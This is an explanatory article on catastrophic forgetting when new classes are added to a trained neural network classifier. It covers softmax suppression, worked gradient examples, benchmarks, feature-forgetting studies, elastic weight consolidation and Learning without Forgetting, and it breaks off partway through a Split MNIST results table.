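# Adding new classes to a trained neural network: catastrophic forgetting and the growing output layer

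## How a classifier's output layer works and what adding a class involves

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A training procedure runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the correct labels become likely. The last layer has one output per class, so the list of classes is built into the network. Adding an output for a new class is easy, but a network that then trains only on examples of that class usually stops recognising the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

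The obvious remedy is to train again on old and new examples together. Companies tend to do this by retraining the whole network from scratch, despite the cost, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But the old examples may not be available. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods for images, mentions robots with little storage and patient records that a system cannot legally keep.

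### From an input to a probability

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the input into a vector of numbers, the features. The output layer, or head, turns the features into one score per class. For each class it holds a weight vector, as long as the feature vector, and usually one further number, the bias. The score, or logit, comes from multiplying each feature by the matching weight, adding up the products and adding the bias:

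logit = weight vector · features + bias

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a photograph has the features (2, 1) and the network knows three animals:

| Class | Weight vector | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
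| Dog | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Horse | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

For instance, the dog's logit is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. Raising e to each of the three logits gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The cat's probability is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, the highest of the three, so the network predicts "cat".

Training measures how wrong that answer is, usually with cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a horse. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the label is "cat", the change to the output layer raises the cat's logit and lowers the other two. It lowers the dog's logit more than the horse's because the network gave dog a higher probability. The weights in the feature extractor also change,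 so the features shift too.

Softmax probabilities always sum to one across the classes, so one class can gain probability only if others lose it. This also leaves no probability for "none of these".

### Adding an output

Adding a class adds one weight vector and one bias to the output layer. The handwritten-digit network in *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) passes 400 features to its output layer, so each digit accounts for 401 parameters in that layer. The earlier layers have about 474,000 parameters in total.

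Adding an output does little harm by itself. Suppose the network above gains a fourth output, for sheep, whose untrained weights give the photograph a logit of 0. The denominator grows from 11.11 to 12.11, and the cat's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.61. The three old logits are unchanged, and cat still has the highest probability. An untrained output could by chance score higher than the cat, but training on sheep alone causes a much bigger problem.

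Some designers instead reserve the outputs in advance. The network in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) has ten output neurons from the start, although its first training data contain only the digits 0 and 1. In *iCaRL* (2016), which introduced an influential method of storing a few old examples, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues recommend reserving space if the designer knows the maximum number of classes, and growing the layer otherwise. In the digit experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, an inactive reserved output always gets probability zero, which makes it equivalent to an output that does not exist yet. They report little difference in accuracy between keeping all outputs active from the beginning and activating each when its class arrives.

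Whether the classes share one head has larger consequences. Suppose the network learns cats and dogs in one round of training, or step, and horses and sheep in the next. With a single shared head, all four logits enter the same softmax and compete. With a separate head per step, the cat logit competes only with the dog logit, and the horse logit only with the sheep logit. This makes classification much easier, but someone has to specify which head to use for each photograph.

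### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Researchers in the 1980s expected new training to disturb old knowledge only mildly. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic. Their network had 28 input units for two digits and an operation, 50 units in the middle, and 24 output units for the answer. They first trained it on the 17 sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no errors, then on the 17 sums that contain a two.

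The network forgot the ones sums almost at once. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that accuracy on them fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that it fell to 20% within the first five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually, and because of this contrast McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them.

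French attributes the forgetting to the network storing all its knowledge in a single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to inputs it has not seen before. The arithmetic network had enough capacity, since it learned ones and twos together without trouble when the sums were mixed. It also forgot without any growth in its output layer, which had the same 24 units throughout. Adding classes brings the same problem and, as the later cases show, others of its own.

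Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the forgetting was so serious. They rebuilt the network, removed the sums that belonged to both sets, and confirmed the collapse. Of 16 ones sums, the network solved on average 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. But when they brought the ones back, mixed with sums containing a three, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so some trace of the ones must have survived in the weights. They then introduced new sums gradually while phasing out old ones, roughly as a school does. Thirty-five passes after its last practice on the ones, the network still solved 91% of them. They attributed the collapse to the strict separation of the two blocks of training.

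This argument is persuasive for children learning arithmetic. It is less helpful for a classifier whose old data are gone, because old and new training are then forced to be strictly separate and the classifier cannot practice on the old data again. French adds that later work found cases where forgetting was more severe and relearning was not quick. Still, the finding that a little practice on old material restores much of what was lost anticipates the methods that keep a few old examples.

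Freezing all of a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning anything new. The trade-off between keeping old knowledge (stability) and acquiring new knowledge (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, and every method for adding classes strikes some balance between the two. Masana and colleagues use the term "intransigence" for the opposite failure to forgetting, a network's resistance to learning the new classes.

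### Three kinds of incremental learning

How hard it is to learn in steps depends on what the network must do at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias distinguish three cases and illustrate them with images of the ten handwritten digits, taught two digits at a time in five steps. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which step an image belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the step and doesn't need to know it, because the possible answers are the same in every step. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among the classes from all the steps without being told the step. The table gives the accuracy in each case for plain training on each pair in turn, with no protection against forgetting, and for joint training on the data of all classes together.

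| Kind | Question about a test image | Pair by pair | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is a 2 or a 3: which? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

If the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, the domain-incremental task is to tell whether a digit is even or odd. Guessing would be right half the time, so 60.1% is also poor. The class-incremental result is about what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits perfectly but labelled every image as one of them.

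The results in the first row are less impressive than they look, because when the step is known, a designer can train a separate small network for each pair of classes, which rules out forgetting. Five such networks reached 99.6%. This doesn't work in the class-incremental case, where one network has to tell a 2 from a 3, which it was trained to do, and also a 1 from a 2, which never appeared together in training. Many methods that do well in the first setting fail in the third, so a claim to have "solved forgetting" means little unless the reader knows which of the three settings was tested.

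Most later work on class-incremental learning broadly follows the definition given by Rebuffi and colleagues, which sets three conditions. The learner must be able to train on a stream of data in which examples of different classes appear at different times. At any moment, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its computation and memory must stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly with the number of classes. The last condition rules out simply storing every example and retraining whenever new data arrives. It allows some growth because even the leanest method needs one more weight vector per class, but it leaves open how much old data a method may keep. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, define the problem as allowing access only to the current step's data, and treat a small store of old examples as a relaxation of that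 rule.

### Benchmarks

Researchers rarely wait for new classes to appear. They take an existing collection of labelled images and feed it to the network in groups.

Split MNIST is the digit problem just described. It has 60,000 small greyscale training images and 10,000 test images, and is mainly a toy problem where a method's failure is informative. Split CIFAR-100 uses colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Researchers usually divide it into ten steps of ten classes, though Rebuffi and colleagues also tried groups of 2, 5, 20 and 50, and some researchers teach half of the classes in the first step and divide the rest. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which are typically added 100 at a time. A subset of 100 classes, added ten at a time, is a substitute that requires less computation.

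### Measures of success

After each step, the experimenter tests the network on all classes taught so far. Final accuracy is the result after the last step. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the results after every step. The two can rank methods differently, as these invented figures for a three-step problem show:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average incremental | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
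| Method A | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Method B | 70% | 55% | 45% | 57% | 45% |

Method A has the higher average accuracy but a much lower final accuracy. The average favours methods that forget because it includes the early tests, when there are few classes and little to forget. A network that learns classes in ten equal steps and recognises its latest group perfectly, but nothing else, scores 100% after the first step, 50% after the second, 33% after the third and 10% after the tenth. Its average incremental accuracy is 29%, though it has forgotten nine tenths of what it learned. Zhou and colleagues measured similar results for plain training on each new group of CIFAR-100 classes in ten steps, with an average of 26.25% and a final accuracy of 9.09%.

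The names can also mislead. Masana and colleagues use "average accuracy" to mean the accuracy averaged over the groups of classes at one moment. If the groups are of equal size, this average after the last step is the final accuracy.

Joint training is the baseline for both measures because it shows what the same network can do when no training data is missing. This baseline varies between networks, so comparing raw percentages across papers is risky. On all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, joint training reached 49.8% accuracy in the experiments of van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias and 68.6% in those of Rebuffi and colleagues, who used a deeper network. An incremental method that reaches 45% would be close to the first baseline but far below the second.

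The order in which classes are added also affects the result. Zhou and colleagues shuffle the classes once and use the same order for every method. This makes the comparison fair but tests only one order. Other researchers average results over a few random orders. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that accuracy can vary substantially between orders and that a small random sample gives little information about the extremes. They found that networks do better when the groups of classes resemble one another, and they use that similarity to search for unusually easy and hard orders to test.

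## Training on the new classes alone

The simplest way to add classes is to add outputs for them and continue training on the new examples with the usual cross-entropy loss. Researchers call this fine-tuning, and most other methods for adding classes modify it. Fine-tuning left the digit network of van de Ven and colleagues at 19.9% accuracy. Much of this failure comes from the rule that updates the weights.

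### How a new example changes the output layer

Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its softmax probability. If the correct class is c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log(sum of e^z_j over all classes j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is p_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since the logit is the weight vector times the features f, plus the bias, the chain rule gives

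gradient for the weight vector of class k = (p_k − y_k) f

The gradient for the bias is p_k − y_k. Training multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameter's current value.

The update therefore adds a multiple of the features to the correct class's weight vector and subtracts a multiple from every other class's. In ordinary training these pushes balance out, because a photograph of a horse pushes the cat weights down and a photograph of a cat pushes them up. But when every example belongs to a new class, y_k is always zero for the old classes. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so every example pushes the old classes' weights down and none pushes them back up.

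This affects old images too. Leaving the biases aside, one update on a new image with features f changes the logits of an old image with features g. Its logit for old class k changes by −η p_k (f · g), and its logit for the new image's class c changes by +η (1 − p_c)(f · g). Many image networks replace negative features with zero, so f · g cannot be negative. In these networks, the old image's logit for its own class never rises, and it falls further the more the two images resemble each other. The biases of the old classes fall regardless of resemblance.

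With cross-entropy loss, the push on an old class weakens as its predicted probability shrinks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding update for the layers below the output layer and concludes that cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting than squared-error loss, where the push depends on the raw logits. This conclusion holds only if the network confidently separates new images from old classes.

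Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits in *Label Mapping Neural Networks with Response Consolidation for Class Incremental Learning*. They trained a network on two digits, added two outputs and then trained it on only the next two digits. When they tested it on the old digits, it concentrated the probability on the new ones. The same happened when they added elastic weight consolidation or Learning without Forgetting, two methods meant to prevent forgetting. They call this effect "softmax suppression" and argue that any such method will fail as long as the old data are missing and all classes train in one softmax. Their remedy is to give each step a separate head.

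### A worked example

A small example shows how the error arises even if the features never change. There are two features and no biases. The old classes A and B have weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the new class C starts at (0, 0). The only training input has features (1, 1) and label C, and the learning rate is 0.5.

At the start, the logits of the training input are 2, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first update subtracts 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.23 from both numbers in A's weight vector, which becomes (1.77, −0.23). It adds 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 to both numbers in C's, which becomes (0.47, 0.47).

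An old input from class A has features (1, 0). Before the update, its logits for A and C were 2 and 0, a margin of 2. After one update, they are 1.77 and 0.47, a margin of 1.30. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with the weights of A and B frozen, so that only C's weights change.

| Updates | Margin of A over C, all weights learning | Margin of A over C, only C learning |
|---|---|---|
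| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| 7 | −0.35 | −0.02 |

From the fifth update on, the network classifies the old input, (1, 0), as C, although every training label was correct. Freezing the old weights delays this error to the seventh update but cannot prevent it, because a longer C vector always lowers the loss on the training input, and at some length C also gets the highest score on the old input.

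The three classes are not inherently in conflict. When all weights are learning, the network classifies the new input correctly after the second update, and it still classifies the old input correctly until the fourth. But C's probability on the training input is still only 0.77 at that point, so the loss keeps changing the weights. Stopping after three updates would have kept both inputs correct, but nobody could have known to stop there without old examples to test.

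### Three sources of failure

Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual Learning in Deep Networks*, distinguish three ways in which an output layer loses old classes. In weight modification, training on new classes changes the old classes' weights. In interference, a new class's weight vector gives old inputs a high score because the network was never trained to distinguish the two classes. In representation drift, the feature extractor changes, so an old image produces different features that the old weights no longer fit.

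The features in the worked example are fixed, so there is no drift. Freezing A and B also removes weight modification, so interference alone causes the error at the seventh update. When A and B are not frozen, weight modification makes the error appear two updates earlier.

Lesort and colleagues used the same separation. They froze the feature extractor in networks pretrained on other images and trained only the output layer, one group of classes at a time. They argue that feature drift can only make things worse, so an output layer that fails with frozen features will also fail when the whole network is trained. An output layer that succeeds with frozen features may still fail once the features change.

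They also rewrote the logit to show what can go wrong:

logit = length of features × length of weight vector × cosine of the angle between them + bias

A class with a long weight vector or a large bias can get the highest score even when the vector's direction fits the input poorly. After a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in five steps of two classes each, the two newest classes had clearly larger weight vectors and biases than the others. The imbalance in the biases was traced largely to changes in the biases of the two classes from the previous step. This is consistent with the gradient, which pushes an old class down in proportion to the probability it still receives, and recently learned classes probably receive the most. The same imbalance develops in the worked example, where after five updates A's weight vector has shrunk from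 length 2 to 1.47 and C's has grown from 0 to 1.99.

Lesort and colleagues tried normalisation and masking. Their WeightNorm layer drops the bias and scales every weight vector to length one. Their CosLayer also ignores the length of the features, so only the angle between the features and each weight vector counts. In the worked example, scaling the weight vectors to length one after the fifth update would give the old input a logit of 0.88 for A and 0.71 for C, so it would again be classified correctly as A. Masking blocks some of the updates. "Single masking" updates only the weight vector of the correct class, which in the example amounts to freezing A and B. "Group masking" updates only the weight vectors of classes present in the current batch.

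WeightNorm and CosLayer usually did better than the other trainable layers at learning new classes in steps. Masking also helped, and CosLayer with single masking was the best combination. WeightNorm without masking trains all classes in one softmax and still performed well, which counts against the broader claim of Zhang and colleagues, at least for fixed features. Removing only the bias made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with methods that correct the newest classes' biases, although the paper suggests that the effect of the bias may depend on the problem.

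The ordinary layer is a competent classifier when all the training data is mixed. Under these conditions on Core50, a collection of images of 50 objects, it reached 76.3%, and WeightNorm reached 77.0%. With single masking, the ordinary layer averaged only 27.3%, and its results varied enormously between runs. Single masking removes the downward pushes that damage old classes, but a network needs those pushes to learn the boundaries between classes when it has all the data.

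Freezing the features can also limit how well a network learns new classes. A feature extractor trained on CIFAR-10 gave at most 17.3% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with an ordinary output layer, even with all the training data available at once. An extractor trained on CIFAR-100 itself gave 64.0%. A network that has to learn classes unlike its earlier ones may therefore need to change its features, even though this causes some drift.

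### Retraining only the head

When a full network forgets, the damage could lie in the features, in the head or in both. The usual test is to freeze the feature extractor after the last step, discard the head and train a new one on data from all the classes. Any accuracy the new head recovers was lost in the old head. Because the test uses the old data, it serves to diagnose forgetting and is not a method for adding classes.

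Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, applied it to ImageNet. Their network first learned 500 classes, then five groups of 100. They kept 20 old images per class, which is slightly gentler than training on new classes alone. The table gives the accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

| Features | Head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 500 classes | Retrained on all classes | 60.4% |
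| After all six steps of fine-tuning | Retrained on all classes | 52.2% |
| After all six steps of fine-tuning | The network's own | 31.5% |
| Joint training on all 1,000 classes | Retrained on all classes | 70.8% |

In this experiment, fine-tuning ended 39.3 points below joint training, and the head and the features each account for about half of the gap. A new head recovers 20.7 points. The remaining 18.6 are due to worse features. Of these, 8.2 points were lost because the features deteriorated after the first step, and 10.4 because joint training improved the features by learning from the later classes and fine-tuning did not.

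The test produced a more surprising result for methods that are supposed to prevent forgetting. With a retrained head, the features of five such methods scored between 62% and 64% after the first step, and again after the last. They had learned almost nothing useful from half of ImageNet. The authors then froze the feature extractor after the first 500 classes and trained only new weight vectors, with a softmax over each step's own classes. They joined all the weight vectors into one head at the end. This network kept no old images and reached 60.5% with its own head, while the five methods reached between 41.0% and 59.8%. (The best of the five used a different order of classes, so that comparison is loose.)

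High accuracy after many steps may therefore mean only that the network stopped changing. Kim and Han concede that the network may learn little more partly because 500 varied classes already provide good features. But joint training scored about ten points higher, so there was still room to improve. A method that adds a new feature extractor at every step gained some of those points, reaching 66.9% with a retrained head.

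### Do the features really remember?

Several research groups had used retrained heads to argue that networks hardly forget their features. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023), Hess, Verwimp and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a retrained head might do well because the features suit images in general, even if nothing specific to the old classes survives.

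They propose measuring forgetting relative to what the network gained when it learned the classes:

relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the step − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the step − accuracy before the step)

These invented figures for a step with five classes show why this matters:

| Head | Before the step | Right after | Later | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
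| The network's own | 20% | 85% | 25% | 60 | 92% |
| Retrained | 65% | 85% | 67% | 18 | 90% |

The features seem to forget much less when forgetting is measured in percentage points. But a retrained head could already reach 65% before the network had seen these classes, so training on them could add less accuracy that might later be lost.

Hess and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 19 groups of five classes from MiniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Except for the first few groups, nearly all of the gain from training on a group later disappeared, in the features as well as at the output. To measure what remained, they trained a second network on the same sequence without one group, and did this for each of the first nine groups. Right after training on the group, the network that included it was ahead by 12 to 23 points when both were given a retrained output layer. By the end of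 the sequence, its lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Almost all of the accuracy that seemed to come from remembering the group could therefore have come from training on the other groups.

They also measured how much this forgetting harms the features a network can use to learn new classes. They saved a copy of the network after every step, joined the features of all the copies and trained a new head on them for a twentieth group that none of the copies had seen. Not counting the gain from the first step, accuracy improved by 27.4% with the joined features and by 9.3% with those of the fine-tuned network alone. Both had learned in the same way, so the difference comes from forgetting.

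Hess and colleagues tested only whether the network could tell apart the five classes within each group, so their results leave out confusion between classes from different groups. Kim and Han's tests include this confusion because they cover all 1,000 classes together.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, reach a similar conclusion about training without old data, using a different analysis. They examined the directions in feature space along which the current classes' averages differ. Soon after a new step began, the old classes' averages had almost no component left in these directions, and the same was true of classes the network had not yet learned. Some information about the old classes survived in other directions, which the current head does not use.

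According to their theory, even this leftover average fades. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the leftover average is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each update. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, it halves about every 14,000 updates. The theory describes the late phase of training, after the loss has reached zero, so it cannot explain the sudden forgetting at the start of a step.

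The two teams differ more about what happens when the network keeps a few old examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues find that even a small store largely protects the features, while the head needs far more, and that the gap closes only when nearly all the old data are available. They attribute this to training, which pulls the few stored images of a class into a tight cluster. Many boundaries separate such clusters perfectly, but most of them misplace the other images of the class. With a store of 20 examples per class, Hess and colleagues found that relative forgetting was at least as bad in the features as at the output, except for the first group of classes. Much of this disagreement comes from how the teams measure forgetting, because Lanzillotta and colleagues count the points lost and Hess and colleagues count the share of the gain that is lost.

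A few examples can be enough to train a head if the features were not trained on them. In Lesort and colleagues' frozen-feature experiments, an ordinary output layer reached 69.0% on Core50 with 1,000 random training images, about 20 per object, compared with 76.3% with all the training images. This supports the idea that the tight clusters cause much of the trouble, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

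### What changes inside the features

Retraining the head shows how much information is missing but not how it disappeared. Masip and colleagues try to explain this by following individual patterns that a network detects, such as a curve or the colour yellow. They assume that a layer represents each pattern as a vector in its activations (the numbers it passes on), and that the vector's length gives the pattern's strength. A pattern can then become harder to read in three ways. Its direction can move towards that of another pattern (overlap), its vector can shrink (fading), or the later layers can keep reading it in the old direction or at the old strength (readout misalignment). Retraining the later layers can in principle repair misalignment, but it cannot restore the information lost through overlap and fading.

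They measure how cleanly a layer represents pattern i, with vector v_i, by its allocated capacity:

capacity of i = (v_i · v_i)² / sum of (v_i · v_j)² over all patterns j, including i

Two patterns of length 1 each have a capacity of 1 if they are at right angles. If they are 60 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5.

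Analysis of a simplified linear model suggests that patterns are vulnerable when they occur in the new data with a different meaning. A pattern that never occurs in the new data receives no gradient and stays unchanged unless weight decay shrinks it. In simulations where old and new tasks used all the same patterns, the network lost 21% of its accuracy when the patterns had the same meaning in both tasks and 33% when they had opposite meanings. The loss was largest, at 36%, when the old patterns were irrelevant to the new task, because training did nothing to preserve them.

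Masip and colleagues then trained a small vision transformer, an image network, on CIFAR-10 in five steps of two classes. With a separate head for each step, the important patterns mainly faded. The researchers rebuilt the old heads to fit the patterns' new directions, but this restored accuracy only for the first step and hardly helped the others, so misalignment was not the main cause of the lost accuracy. When all classes shared one head, the patterns faded less and overlapped more. The researchers consider these results preliminary. The experiment used one small network and ten classes, and the tool that identifies the patterns only approximates them.

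Their results also differ from earlier work on which layers change. Kim and Han found that fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers, but in the transformer with separate heads, the patterns in earlier layers grew stronger during later steps. The measurement may explain part of the difference. Kim and Han's similarity score is unaffected by a uniform change in the scale of a layer's activations, so it would not detect patterns that all grew by the same factor.

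## Elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting

Fine-tuning causes forgetting because nothing stops the new examples from changing the weights that old classes depend on. Two widely used methods are designed to limit this without keeping old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls important weights back towards their old values. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change freely but trains the network to reproduce its old outputs. Both work well in task-incremental learning, where the network is told which step each test image belongs to, but far less well in class-incremental learning.

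### Anchoring the important weights

In a large network, many settings of the weights perform equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore expected some setting that suits the new data to lie close to the old one. EWC looks for it by minimising

loss on the new data + (λ/2) × sum over all weights i of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

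Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value at the end of the previous step, and F_i is its importance for the old data. Each term acts like a spring with stiffness F_i that pulls the weight back toward θ*_i, and λ scales the stiffness of all the springs.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights in light of the data. For old data A and new data B,

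log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information from the old data is in the middle term, the logarithm of the posterior. With the exact posterior, training would not need the old data. Nobody can calculate it for a network of useful size, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty.

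The width of the curve comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities react to a small change in a weight. For one old input, the calculation takes the derivative of each class's log probability with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over the classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities. F_i is the mean of this over the old inputs. For the output-layer weight that connects feature f_j to class k, it simplifies to

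F = mean of p_k (1 − p_k) f_j²

This weight counts as important if its feature is often active and the predicted probability of class k is often well away from 0 and 1. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information also equals the loss's second derivative, so the penalty is strongest on the weights whose changes raise the old loss most steeply.

The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The digit network of van de Ven and colleagues has about 478,000 parameters, so its matrix would have about 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and so ignores how weights act together. For example, if the old outputs depend only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves those outputs the same, but EWC penalises both changes.

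To see how the penalty works, suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old step, with importances 2 and 0.4. The new data require the weights to add up to 4, and the new loss is half the squared shortfall. Without a penalty, gradient descent moves both weights equally. The last column assumes that the quadratic describes the old loss exactly.

| Training | Final weights | New loss | Rise in old loss |
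|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (2, 2) | 0 | 1.20 |
| Stiffness of 1.2 for both weights | (1.63, 1.63) | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.25, 2.25) | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.08, 1.38) | 1.18 | 0.04 |

With λ = 1, EWC mostly changes the less important weight, and both losses are lower than when penalizing changes to both weights equally. With λ = 10, the network barely learns the new data.

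Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern on Permuted MNIST, where each step shuffles the pixels of the digit images in a new fixed way. Equal stiffness kept accuracy on the first step fairly high but prevented the network from learning the second properly, while EWC learned many permutations with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC. Adding EWC let the network learn several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. Neither experiment added classes, since the ten digits and the set of joystick actions stayed the same.

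Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a weakness in the importance values when they added noise only to weight combinations that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information. This noise hurt the score as much as noise spread according to importance. They concluded that the method too readily treats weights as unimportant.

EWC's penalties also accumulate. If a weight is equally important in every step and λ is 1, then after t steps the next step can move it only 1/(t + 1) of the way to the value that minimizes that step's own loss. *NORACL* (2026), which proposes networks that grow as they learn, derives this kind of decay for EWC in a fixed-size network.

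A related method, synaptic intelligence (SI), estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. At each update, it multiplies the weight's change by the negative of its gradient, which approximates how much that change lowered the loss. When training on the current classes ends, it adds up these products and divides the total by the square of the weight's net change plus a small constant, which was 0.1 in the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues. If a weight's net change is 0.5 and its total is 0.2, its importance is 0.2 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.57.

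### Reproducing the old outputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, argue that it is better to constrain outputs than weights, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. Their method has four stages:

1. Run each new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives the old classes.
2. Add outputs for the new classes, with random weights.
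3. Freeze the old weights and train only the new outputs until they settle.
4. Unfreeze everything and train on the sum of two losses: cross-entropy on the new labels, and a distillation loss that grows as the old classes' probabilities depart from the recorded ones.

Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph of a sheep the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. LwF takes the square root of each and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.07, 0.22 and 0.70. This gives more influence to the small probabilities, which show that the sheep looks more like a dog than a cat. The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between these softened targets and the new network's probabilities, softened in the same way. Li and Hoiem got similar results with other loss functions in its place.

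The network would forget nothing if its outputs stayed the same on every old image, but LwF can compare outputs only on new images, which may not activate the features that the old classes rely on. To test this, Li and Hoiem took a network trained on ImageNet or on Places365, which covers 365 kinds of scene, and taught it 200 species of bird or the ten handwritten digits, with a separate head for the new classes. The table gives the accuracy on the old data afterwards.

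| Old and new data | Old weights frozen | Fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then birds | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Places365, then birds | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet, then digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) lost 2.3 points of ImageNet accuracy when it learned birds and 7.3 when it learned digits, which look unlike anything in ImageNet. Joint training lost almost nothing when digits were added, so one network could learn both sets of classes. LwF's loss came from using digit images as a poor substitute for the ImageNet images. On birds, LwF scored 57.7%, slightly above fine-tuning (57.0%) and well above the frozen network (52.5%).

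Errors can also build up over several steps. Before each step, LwF records new targets from the latest network, so the targets reflect any forgetting that has already happened. When Li and Hoiem added classes in three groups, LwF fell behind joint training on the original data.

### The 2022 comparison

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested twelve methods under the same conditions in all three kinds of incremental learning. For Split MNIST they used a network with two layers of 400 units before the output layer. Each of the five steps had 2,000 updates on batches of 128 images, and they ran each experiment 20 times. For Split CIFAR-100 they used five convolutional layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and then froze, followed by two trainable layers of 2,000 units. Each of the ten steps had 5,000 updates on batches of 256 images, and they ran each experiment ten times. They randomly assigned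 the classes to steps in every run.

They calculated EWC's Fisher values exactly and tuned λ. Methods that store images could keep 100 per class, and methods that generate imitations of old data had up to three times as many parameters as the others. The tables give final accuracy in percent. A dash means they did not run the method in that setting.

**Split MNIST**

| Method | Means of protection | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
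|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| Joint training | All data together | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |
| Separate networks | One small network per step | 99.57 | – | – |
| XdG | Switches off different units in each step | 99.10 | – | – |
| EWC | Anchors weights | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| SI | Anchors weights | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 |
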